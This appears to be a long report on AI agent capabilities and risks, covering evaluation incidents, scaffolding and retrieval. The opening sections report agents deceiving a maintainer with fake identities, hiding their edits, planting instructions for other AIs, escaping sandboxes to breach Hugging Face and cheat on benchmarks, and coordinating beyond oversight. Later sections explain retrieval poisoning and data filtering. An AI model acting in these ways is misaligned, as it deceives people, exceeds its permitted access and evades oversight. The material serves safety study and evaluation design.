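That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code, and tried to plant hidden instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might pick them up. Separately, one agent left public notes offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts left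 behind for them.

A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it judged that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being careful. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

Two of the 19 actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's disclosure indicated that neither involved deceiving people (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*).

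AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced that it had made three changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing:

- It tightened control of internet access. The plan in August was to build fine-grained network controls into the cyber ranges, and to require staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.
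- It introduced monitoring of evaluations as they run, designed to flag or block actions outside the exercise. The traffic alert in July had come from general security monitoring, after the fact.
- It reassessed how it designs evaluations. Designers should now assume that a capable model may exceed its remit and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the intended route to a solution exists.

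AISI described these changes as the first phase of the work. They mostly limit what an agent can reach and how long it can go unnoticed, so they should help even if a model behaves badly. They may also make the tests less realistic, because a real attacker can use the whole internet. AISI says it is trying to keep the evaluations as realistic as they need to be, but some of what a model can do could still go undetected in tests on a tightly controlled network.

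### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents started with much less access. On 8 July 2026 the company began running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents, using several models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation. The agents could use the internet only to install software packages, through an internal package store called Artifactory. The trade publication SC Media UK reports that the agents "spent a substantial amount of inference compute" trying to get open internet access.

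According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used Artifactory in unexpected ways to communicate with one another in May, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. They then exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw in it to get out of their sandbox and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to a message board that OpenAI had never approved, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also accessed production credentials and some internal data. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have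 led it to respond sooner.

The agents used the message board to coordinate the attack over several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to cheat by taking the exercise's solutions from Hugging Face, so the agents were still trying to do better on their assigned task. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had received an impossible task by mistake.

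### Access or tendency?

Neither group of agents could have reached anybody without a network connection, but having one explains less about why some agents attacked and others did not.

In AISI's evaluation, 112 of the 122 runs stayed within the exercise, although AISI had opened the internet for the whole evaluation. The models also differed, as the counts in AISI's account imply:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
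|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 |

If access alone had caused the behaviour, the rates should have been more similar. Still, the table does not prove that Mythos 5 was more inclined to behave this way. The runs were not independent, since later agents reused what earlier ones had left. A weaker model might also have avoided the behaviour only because it lacked the necessary skill.

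AISI's setup contributed in other ways. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within its limits. But the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI (2026) later examined how alignment failures, in which a model does not act as people intend, contributed alongside the weaknesses in the test environment.

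Anthropic has published a more direct test of how models tend to behave, prompted by four incidents in which a Claude model attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise because a configuration error had given it internet access. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It then built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going beyond the permitted limits and gave it to several models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

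The exercise was the same, so the 50-point difference comes from the models, not their access. It is less certain how well this difference carries over to real systems. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case.

Anthropic also reran parts of the original incidents with altered evidence. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it carried on in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The tools stayed the same throughout, so a sentence or two of information could change how a model used them, though the effect differed between the two models.

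Anthropic studied three of its incidents in depth and found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three. Evaluators had switched such classifiers off to measure ability, as AISI had. The agents therefore had wider access and fewer safeguards than an ordinary user's agent.

The access that the company granted explains less of OpenAI's incident than of AISI's. AISI's agents used access that was already open to them, while OpenAI's agents had permission only to install packages and got the rest by finding a flaw. Their skill at finding flaws and their persistence explain most of how they got from the package store to Hugging Face's servers. Scale also mattered, because the roughly 700 attackers were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. Even an uncommon tendency was enough once the agents could communicate and build on each other's work.

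It would be risky to assume that newer models will have milder tendencies, as Anthropic's newer models did. In September 2026, AISI found that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, more often than the company's earlier models had.

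## Scaffolding and computing time

OpenAI's agents could work on the Hugging Face attack for several days only because a scaffold kept them running. A better scaffold can also get better results from the same model and tools, although researchers disagree about how much better.

### The parts of a scaffold

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to find out why its website charges some customers twice. The agent has a copy of the code and a command line. The simplest scaffold is the loop from the weather example, with commands in place of weather lookups.

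Scaffolds also supply instructions, such as to reproduce a bug before changing any code. These instructions can be long. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that the instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, take up 16,600 tokens, which the software sends again at every step. The equivalent text in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line, takes up 800 tokens.

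A model keeps nothing from one step to the next, so the scaffold has to resend the history of the work each time. That history grows with every command, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Scaffolds with context management shorten or summarise older material before the window fills up. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested this on 169 software bugs with a window of only 20,480 tokens. The model fully fixed 43 bugs when the scaffold sent it the whole conversation, and 72 when the scaffold trimmed old tool results and stepped in whenever the work stalled or repeated itself.

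Few leading models are limited to such a small context window. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three in several scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, and all three had windows of a million tokens. Context management probably matters less with a larger window. mini-SWE-agent has no context management, and with one model it overflowed the window on 11 of 45 hard tasks, but Liu and Han found that two scaffolds with context management also failed most of those tasks.

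Planning, checking and dividing the work are optional. A scaffold can have the model write a plan before it changes the shop's code. It can check a proposed fix by running the shop's tests or by asking another copy of the model to review it. It can also have one copy read the payment code while another searches the error logs. This saves time and gives each copy its own context window, but one of them then has to combine the findings.

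Finally, a scaffold needs a rule for when to stop. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran three coding scaffolds 100 times each. Fourteen of the OpenHands-SDK runs ended in a plausible but wrong solution, and none of the Goose or OpenCode runs did. Goose usually stopped when it was stuck, while OpenCode more often ran out of time.

Even one sentence about stopping can change an agent's results. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) replaced an instruction to keep working until the task was complete with one to stop and report any difficulty. A script answered each report by reminding the agent of its goal and telling it to continue, and nobody read the reports. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, the change raised average scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and its settings. It made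 little difference on practical command-line tasks.

### Three ways to organise the work

Suppose a question asks how many people lived in a certain bridge's town when the bridge opened. The agent has to find the town and the opening date, then look up a census. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three designs on questions of roughly this kind, which take web searches, files and several steps of reasoning:

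- ReAct is a simple act-and-observe loop. The model looks up the bridge, reads the result and decides what to search for next. Each step can respond to the one before, but nothing makes the model consider the question as a whole.
- In a planner-executor, the model first writes a plan without using any tools. A fresh copy then carries out the plan. This keeps the work in order, but a planner without tools may not discover that two bridges share the name.
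- The planner-actor-rater is a multi-agent design, with the same model in three roles. The planner lists the steps, the actor carries them out, and the rater either accepts the answer or gives a reason for rejecting it, after which the planner revises the plan. The rater may notice that the answer is about the wrong bridge. As a copy of the same model, it may also make the same mistake.

Before each step, METR's Triframe scaffold has several copies of the model propose actions and other copies rate them. It then runs only the top-rated action.

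Starace tested five models with three attempts at each question. These are the percentages of correct answers on the harder of two sets of questions:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

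For Opus 4.7, the best and worst designs are 14 points apart in the table, but Starace's headline figure for the same comparison is 28 points. The difference comes from runs that crashed because of a fault in Anthropic's software interface. The table counts these runs as wrong answers, while the 28-point figure excludes them, which assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. That assumption is probably too optimistic, because the crashes tended to happen after the software had trimmed a long history, and hard questions are more likely to lead to long runs. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

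Some of that gap may also come from differences in tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two designs had a search tool and a text editor. The planner-executor and the planner-actor-rater had identical tools, and Opus's scores with them differed by only about four points. But Haiku scored 20 points higher with the planner-actor-rater, and Gemini scored 11 points higher with the planner-executor. The way a scaffold organises the work can substantially affect performance even when the tools are the same, and which design works better can depend on the model.

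### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Letting a model reason longer can help a lot. In Rodionov's general-purpose scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored 27.6% on the puzzle games at one reasoning setting and 50.5% at the next, for about 1.7 times the computing cost. A scaffold built for the games reached 53.2% at the lower setting, but at nearly seven times the cost. On the command-line tasks, the higher setting added only about three points.

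A long run sometimes just means that the agent is stuck. In Dan and colleagues' tests on software tasks, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one.

With repeated attempts, the arithmetic is simple. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%.

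The formula can be badly wrong if 5% is an average over very different tasks. Suppose a model succeeds half the time against one target in ten and never against the rest. Its average is 5%, but 50 attempts at a randomly chosen target have only about a 10% chance of producing at least one success.

Real tasks do differ in difficulty. Liu and Han ran the same models repeatedly on 45 hard coding tasks. Given the models' success rates, two runs of the same model would have disagreed on roughly 30–50% of the tasks if all were equally difficult for it, but they typically disagreed on 13%. The models mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks each time, so further attempts would have turned fewer failures into successes than the formula predicts. Varying the instructions or the model between attempts may help, because the attempts are then less likely to fail for the same reason.

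The operator must also be able to recognise a success. If each answer has a 5% chance of being right, someone who generates 50 but cannot check them can only pick one at random, and their chance of being right is still 5%. An imperfect check helps up to a point. If a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, it will accept about 2.5 correct answers and 2.4 wrong ones out of 50, so an operator who uses the first accepted answer will be right about half the time. Generating 500 answers would not improve those odds, because the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones would stay the same.

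Repeated attempts are more useful for kinds of harm where success is easy to check. An attacker can tell that an exploit works when it opens a restricted file, but a novice with 50 different laboratory protocols might need weeks to find out which, if any, is sound.

### What $100,000 bought in cryptography

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check, for example, that a website is authentic. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours of work, at an estimated cost of $100,000.

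The scaffold resembled Claude Code and ran several copies of the model together in a sandbox, with mathematical software and access to published research. A researcher with a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this branch of cryptography occasionally gave advice, mostly on things like how to keep track of ideas.

The attack uses a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but nobody had shown how to find one. One copy of the model looked into the idea and rejected it too soon. A second copy found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked. A single copy might have ended the search after rejecting the idea.

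For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 operations to 2^38. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, points out that the attack extends well-known tools and uses no fundamentally new mathematics. The post calls this particularly concerning because it makes the problem well suited to AI.

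The attack was also easy to check. The model wrote code that carries it out from beginning to end, so anyone can see whether it recovers the key.

A second project, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, was much harder to check. Mythos Preview took about a week and a billion tokens of output to make the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs an impossible amount of data, so nobody can test it by running it. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

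The HAWK result shows what an agent can achieve with a large budget when the result is easy to verify. It does not show how much the budget or the scaffold contributed, because Anthropic reported no comparison with a smaller budget or a single copy of the model. $100,000 is also not a reliable estimate of what the next such discovery would cost, since Anthropic's searches on three other well-known algorithms had found only improvements of less than tenfold.

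### How much does the choice of scaffold matter?

Starace's comparison suggests that the choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. So does *Just a Wrapper?*, in which Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at the MIT FutureTech research group analysed published results for 18 models on several benchmarks. After they allowed for price and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy, which they estimate is worth roughly two years of ordinary progress in the price of running models.

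METR came to a very different conclusion in February 2026. People often told its staff that their simple scaffolds must understate what models could do, because so much work had gone into commercial ones. So METR compared Claude Code with ReAct using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code, with Triframe using GPT-5. It measured the time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that an agent can complete about half the time.

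Neither commercial scaffold did significantly better: Claude Code was compared with ReAct, and Codex with Triframe. When METR resampled its results to see how much they depended on the particular tasks, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR also quadrupled the token budget for Claude Code to 32 million, and the preliminary result barely changed. This fits METR's 2024 experiment, in which better scaffolds brought only a small and uncertain gain.

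The test may have slightly disadvantaged the commercial products, which their makers designed for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although no user was there to respond. METR's connections to the two products were also still rough, and METR thought extra instructions might have improved performance moderately.

A difference between two scaffolds may also be just ordinary variation between runs. To check, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. No scaffold was best across all the models.

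There were exceptions in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on a larger set of tasks. One likely reason is that OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

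### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Vats and Golev found that the share of tasks solved differed by only 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, but the tokens used for each solved task differed by up to about 40-fold. With only 50 tasks, the true size of the largest gap in tasks solved could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 18 points. The 40-fold figure is also less dramatic than it looks, because the scaffolds may count tokens differently and many of those tokens are old history that the software resends, for which providers charge much less. When Liu and Han compared costs in money, the most expensive scaffold cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with one model, but less than 10% more with some others.

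A lower cost can increase a hazard even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. If attempts cost a quarter as much, an attacker can make four for the same money. If each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 5% to 19%. If attempts cost a hundredth as much, it rises to 99%. A safety test that records only the success rate of a single attempt would miss this increase.

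The quality of the baseline explains more of the disagreement. In one comparison that Liu and Han describe, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A gain over the first version would mostly reflect its poor setup. Gundlach and colleagues compared most scaffolds with one general-purpose design that makes the model write Python code for every action. They warn that a different baseline would have changed many of their results, and that scaffolds built for one benchmark may not work as well elsewhere. METR's baselines were simple, but its staff had used them for a long time and knew they worked.

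The effect of a scaffold also depends on the task. Most of the studies that found small effects used coding tasks, where the model can run its code, see the errors and try again in almost any scaffold. The puzzle games reward an agent for keeping good records of what it has tried, which a scaffold can help with. Very easy tasks leave little room for a scaffold to make a difference. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds. Two of the models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, and their results varied by only 0.9 and 1.7 points. The results of the weakest model, Inkling, varied by 7.5 points.

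This helps explain why two studies seem to disagree. Dan and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task, while Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds mattered more than models. Dan and colleagues compared three capable models in three general-purpose coding scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues used a wider range of models and scaffolds, many of them specialised, and adjusted their scores for price. Such results depend on what the researchers chose to vary, so neither study measures how important scaffolds are in general.

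Budgets also differed. Lewis's gain came with a very small context window, where a scaffold that saves space helps most. In Rodionov's puzzle games, every scaffold that scored higher also cost more to run with the same model and settings. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra computing time, and Rodionov could not separate this from the effect of the scaffold itself.

Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so a scaffold that prompted for a plan may have made up for reasoning that the models would normally do. Liu and Han found weak evidence for this explanation in a small check. When they turned off reasoning in one model, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. They used only 45 tasks, so the 11-point drop amounts to five tasks.

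These differences explain much of the dispute. Replacing one competent general-purpose coding scaffold with another usually changes a capable model's success rate by a few percentage points. The effect can be far larger when the baseline is poor, the context window is small, or the task needs organisation that the model does not provide itself. Nearly all of these comparisons used ordinary coding, research questions or games, so it is hard to say whether the effect on the most dangerous tasks would be small or large.

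### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

Safety testing would be easier if an evaluator's choice of scaffold mattered less with each new model. Some recent data on coding point in this direction. The software company Ramp ran 13 models both in their developers' own scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command line, and the blogger micjm (2026) analysed the results in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% in its own scaffold and 73.0% in the generic one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.4 points higher in the generic scaffold, while the much weaker GPT-6 Luna scored 9.8 points lower.

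The models' general ability was only weakly related to how many points they lost. It explained about 30% of the variation, and a trend this strong would appear by chance about one time in 20 if ability made no difference. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder had nearly the same ability score, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. Some models may depend on their own scaffold because their developers trained them in it.

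In a plan published before the experiment, Starace predicted that the leading models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, but this prediction failed on the harder questions. With the crashed runs left out, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the easier questions was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as predicted. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive. If the crashed runs count as wrong answers, the gaps on the harder questions are 20, 10 and 14 points, which still do not shrink steadily as the models get stronger.

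A better scaffold adds little on easy questions that a model can already answer in any scaffold. It may still help a lot on questions at the edge of the model's ability, and the stronger the model, the harder those questions are. This would also explain why Fable 5 could finish Pokémon with a minimal harness yet benefited more than an older model from keeping notes in another game.

Rodionov's puzzle games allow a closer look. The specialised scaffold gave the model no rules or solutions. It organised the records by level and attempt, required a written description of how each game worked, and had a script restart lost games. This table compares it with the general-purpose scaffold:

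| Model and reasoning setting | General score | Specialised score | Lead in points | Share of the general scaffold's shortfall removed | Cost relative to general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 53.2% | 25.6 | 35% | 6.8 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 71.1% | 20.7 | 42% | 4.0 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 92.2% | 21.4 | 73% | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 97.9% | 8.3 | 79% | 1.7 times |

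The specialised scaffold's lead falls from about 26 points to 8 with the stronger model, but a model that already scores 89.6% can gain at most 10.4 points. Measured against the points still missing, the scaffold helped the strongest configuration most, removing 79% of its shortfall compared with 35% for the weakest. It also became relatively cheaper to use. Whether stronger models need scaffolds less therefore depends on whether one counts the points gained or the share of failures removed. The share of failures removed may be more informative if a single failure would stop an attack.

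The general agent could have done most of this organising itself, since it had the same information about the games, a workspace for notes and instructions on when to restart. Yet when Rodionov used a script to handle only the restarts, the general agent closed between 34% and 60% of its remaining gap to the specialised agent. Even a strong model may not reliably follow a useful procedure it already has.

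Models can also improve their own scaffolds. In the AES project, Mythos Preview at first judged the problem impossible and gave up. A researcher replied that models tend not to try such problems without a lot of prompting. In response, the model rewrote its own scaffold, adding instructions to search for genuinely new ideas, and soon began to find some. The researcher had to notice that the model had given up too early, but did not have to design the new scaffold.

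## Access to data: retrieval, search and memory

The scaffold in the HAWK project gave Claude Mythos Preview access to published research, so the model could use more than what it had learned in training. New documents can change what a model can do, and whom it could harm, without changing its weights.

### How retrieval works

Suppose a company that repairs lifts wants its engineers to be able to question a model about 4,000 pages of manuals and old repair reports. That is about two million words, too many to put into the model's input with every question. Retrieval picks out the few passages that seem relevant:

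1. Software splits the documents into passages of a few hundred words.
2. A second, smaller model turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores the lists and the passages in an index.
3. An engineer asks why a lift keeps stopping between floors. The small model turns the question into a list of numbers too, and the software looks for the passages whose lists are closest to it.
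4. The software puts the best matches, say the top five, into the main model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer.

A common measure of closeness between a question q and a passage p is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the lists' vector lengths. If the question's list is (3, 4) and the list for a passage about door sensors is (4, 3), the similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. For a passage about invoices with the list (4, −3), the similarity is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. Many systems also match exact words, because two different part numbers can have nearly the same embedding.

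The main model receives only the selected passages. If a safety warning is in the next passage and the software doesn't select that passage, the model will answer without the warning. A test of such a system therefore measures the document collection and the search as well as the model.

### Web search, long documents and memory

Live web search returns whatever pages the search engine finds at that moment, so the company no longer decides what is in the collection. A user can also skip the search and supply a whole document. According to the Kimi website, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a context window of a million tokens, which is enough for several long manuals.

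Memory consists of notes that the software saves in one session and adds to the model's input in a later one. If an engineer mentions that a building has an unusual motor, the model can take this into account next month.

| Form of access | Who can influence the text | How long the text stays available |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Anyone who can add to the collection | Until someone removes it from the index |
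| Live web search | Anyone who can publish a web page | Usually for one session |
| Document from the user | The user and the document's author | Usually for one conversation |
| Memory | The user, the model and the authors of anything it has read | Until someone deletes the note |

### Three ways documents change a hazard

Documents can fill gaps in a model's specialist knowledge. A model may have learned how lifts work in general but nothing about a controller that one small firm made in the 1990s. With the manual in its input, it can explain that controller's error codes. Given a paper on a dangerous laboratory technique, it could explain that too.

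They can also expose private information. Some of the repair reports contain entry codes for customers' buildings, and the search will find them for anyone who asks unless the software checks permissions before it selects passages. The check also has to cover combinations of reports, because one might give an address, another the entry code, and a third might mention that the owner is away until June. Memory adds a risk if the software shares notes between users.

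False or planted documents can steer the model. Prompt injection hides an instruction in a document, but a false statement can be enough. If someone adds a page saying that a certain brake needs no annual test, the model may repeat it to an engineer. Retrieval systems often rank passages by cosine similarity, which measures how closely a passage resembles the question, whether or not it is true, so an attacker who can guess the question can write a page that ranks highly. If the system retrieves the top five passages from a collection of 10,000, a false passage can reach the model by ranking among those five, even if all the others are correct. If the model then saves the claim as a note, it can affect later answers even after someone has deleted the page.

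The company can reduce this risk by restricting who may add documents and by showing engineers the source of each claim. With web search, it can only show the sources.

### Dangerous knowledge left out of training

Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works, including when someone supplies the missing material later.

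The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first filtered out biology text that might help someone make a weapon. They used an existing language model to draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on such topics. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. The researchers used a small classifier to decide which of the rest to keep. This two-stage filter needed less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more terms, which removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training.

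The researchers tested the filtered models with questions about harmless biology closely related to weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, so they used harder versions. On one of these, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

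The protection is much weaker when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already had a suitable dataset could reverse the filter for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues also thought data would be the main obstacle. The dataset they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make.

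Supplying the information in the input required no training. To test this, a language model was used to write 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. Filtered and unfiltered models both answered well when given the summary. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking mostly failed, even when the text contained the answer. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

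The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary, so they tested reading comprehension. The results do not show that a filtered model could plan a long project from many papers, where gaps in its background knowledge might matter more. The models were also small and deliberately undertrained, and a stronger one would probably make better use of the information it was given.

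A developer that keeps control of its model could turn this weakness into a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the knowledge out of the weights and storing it in a database that the model can access only when serving trusted users. A thief who copied the weights would then not get the knowledge.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar with hacking, but the effect was much smaller. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training before it released the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%.

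The cuts lowered the share of tasks that the model solved from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. They also did little to limit what attackers could download, because a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

One likely reason for the small effect is that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so removing data from the later training would not have removed what K3 already knew. Hacking also relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in only a few documents, which does not describe programming skill.

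An agent can also look up information it didn't learn in training. In August, K3 escaped from a test sandbox and went online to find a benchmark's answers.

### When the information is already public

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that giving a model public documents adds much danger. Anyone who can give a model a search tool can use that tool themselves, so the model probably adds little.

The argument is convincing for a single document that is easy to find, because someone who has the right paper open can read it. Hong and colleagues' trial also gives the argument some support, since novices with AI did not do significantly better on the core tasks than novices with the internet alone.

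The argument is weaker when the useful material is scattered. A person then has to know which terms to search for, find the relevant pages among thousands, notice where they contradict each other and adapt the result to the equipment at hand. Retries help here as they did in the five-step task. If six facts are in six different documents and each search has an independent 80% chance of success, allowing three searches per fact instead of one raises the chance of finding all six from 26% to about 95%. A person could also make the extra searches, but they are tedious by hand and cost little with an agent.

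In one demonstration on the Kimi website, K3 ran more than 2,800 web searches and page fetches for a single report on the history of a type of computer chip. It gathered over 11,000 pages of material, which would take a person more than 180 hours to read at a minute a page. The demonstration shows how much material an agent can process, but it is a company's showcase and doesn't measure accuracy.

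bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) is a small comparison of the quality of reports by models with tools for finding and reading papers. Several models were asked to explain a harmless technique for breaking open human cells in patient samples. An expert in the subject scored the best reports, by Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model, at 85% and praised how they brought the findings together. The DeepSeek report took less than four minutes and cost five cents. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds.

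The test used one question and one grader, and nobody gave the same models the question without the search tools. It shows that an agent can summarise scattered research well and cheaply, but the models may already have known much of the answer.

Both views can be right about different people. An expert who knows the literature mainly saves time. A novice could gain more, because the agent does searching that a novice would not know how to do. But the novice would still have to spot errors in the summary and apply it, as in Hong and colleagues' trial. To measure what access adds, a trial would have to compare three groups on a task that no single document explains: people with only a search engine, people with only a model, and people with a model that can search.

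### Controls on hazardous datasets

Once hazardous data reaches the open web, nobody can recall it, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out. The most detailed current proposal therefore covers only new data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, would sort data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | Data | Main condition for access |
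|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | Measurements of traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Measurements of traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
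| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural forms | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, where they would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and receive only results that have been checked. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as to government-funded scientists.

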